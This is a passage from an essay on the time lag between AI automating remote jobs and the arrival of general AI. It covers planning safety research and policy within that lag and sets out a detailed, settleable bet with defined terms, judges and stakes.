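Governments can't leave everything until the effects appear, either. Sarma and colleagues say that expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislative and administrative work. Wyden's bill partly deals with this by setting the rules in advance and paying the longer benefits only when unemployment rises. Many of the other recent bills described in CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) would create training programmes. These programmes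 need a forecast of when AI will do the work in practice, because someone has to choose what to teach before the jobs disappear.

### Planning safety research

An AI developer may care less about how long the lag lasts than about how much safety research can be done during it. Suppose the safety team has a programme that would take three years without AI's help, and in Future 1 the team has 18 months. If AI makes the team 1.7 times as productive, which is Greenblatt's estimate for AI research labour in general, the team can do about 2.6 years' worth of work in that time and won't quite finish. If AI doubles the team's output, it will finish just in time.

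A manager who measured the lag only in calendar time might cancel a programme that the team could finish. The opposite mistake is to assume that AI will speed up safety work as much as the rest of AI research. Observing how a system behaves over a year of use takes a year, however productive the researchers are. The developer therefore needs to estimate both how much research effort fits into the lag and how many years the slowest steps will take.

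Calendar time is also a poor guide to how much AI will change between safety reviews. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. If a company held one review a year throughout, each review in the later period would have covered nearly twice as many points of progress.

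A single release can make progress look faster than it is. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher on the company's version of the index than a model released two months earlier, a gain that had previously taken roughly six months. But a commenter on the piece pointed out that the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend. A developer that had planned for six months of progress every two months would have rushed its safety work, perhaps dropping the slower experiments. And if Lewis is right about the intervals, a given number of points doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of safety research.

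### A claim that two people could bet on

People who bet on AI have found ways to prevent arguments about who won. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* gives the exact wording that would settle each condition. For example, on a coding benchmark, only a model's first answer counts, and the program must pass every test. In the bet described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the conditions came from a Metaculus question, with one stated exception, and Mowshowitz was to settle any dispute.

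The following claim does the same for the lag. It measures time to prepare, so it uses years.

> At least six of the ten jobs listed below will become automatable three years or more before general AI exists.

| Choice | Term of the bet |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Accountant, bookkeeper, customer support agent, financial analyst, insurance underwriter, lawyer, management consultant, market researcher, software developer and translator. Each counts equally. Only duties that existed on 1 January 2019 and that people can do remotely count. |
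| Automatable | An AI service does 30 complete assignments in the job without human help, except that it may question the client. Specialists who don't know which work is the AI's judge it at least as good as a professional's in 15 or more. They also find its work unusable no more often than the professionals'. |
| General AI | One fixed system, including its tools, passes this test in at least 19 of 20 jobs. These are the ten above and ten that the panel draws at random from the remote jobs in O\*NET after the developer has fixed the system. It also passes on 30 assignments that each combine two or more of the 20 jobs. |
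| Access and price | For both events, any adult in the United States can buy the service, and it costs no more per assignment than the professional. |
| Dates | An event happens on the day the public first gets the versions that pass, even if the tests come later. |
| Unit | Calendar years between the two events. No reference date is needed. |
| Adoption and pauses | It doesn't matter how many people use the services. Time during a pause counts like any other time. |
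| Judges | Each bettor names one person, and those two name a third. The panel decides by majority, using published trials that follow these rules or, if there are none, the closest published evidence. |
| Result | The claim is false if general AI arrives less than three years after the sixth job passes. Otherwise it is true. The panel rules four years after the sixth job passes, which leaves a year for late test results. |
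| Deadline | The bet is void if fewer than six jobs have passed by 31 December 2039. |
| Stakes | On 1 January 2027 the supporter of the claim pays the doubter $500. The doubter keeps it if the claim is false, repays $1,000 if it is true and returns $500 if the bet is void. Repayments include interest at the one-year US Treasury rate on the signing date. |

The list leaves out chief executives and venture capitalists because nobody could give them 30 comparable assignments. General AI can't arrive before the start event under these definitions, because a system that passes in 19 of the 20 jobs must pass in at least nine of the ten on the list.

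The doubter gets paid first because she wins if general AI arrives quickly, and by then $500 might not mean much to her. The interest compensates the supporter for having money tied up for years, which Sarma and colleagues see as a problem with long-range prediction markets.

The bettors will have to rely on other people's trials, because 300 human assignments for the ten listed jobs would cost about $190,000 at the average price of a project in the Remote Labor Index.

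In Future 1 the doubter wins, because general AI arrives 18 months after the jobs become automatable. In Future 3 the supporter wins and collects $1,000 plus interest in 2034, six years before general AI arrives. Future 2 also has a lag of more than three years, but the jobs don't become automatable until 2045, so the supporter has already gotten the $500 back by then.
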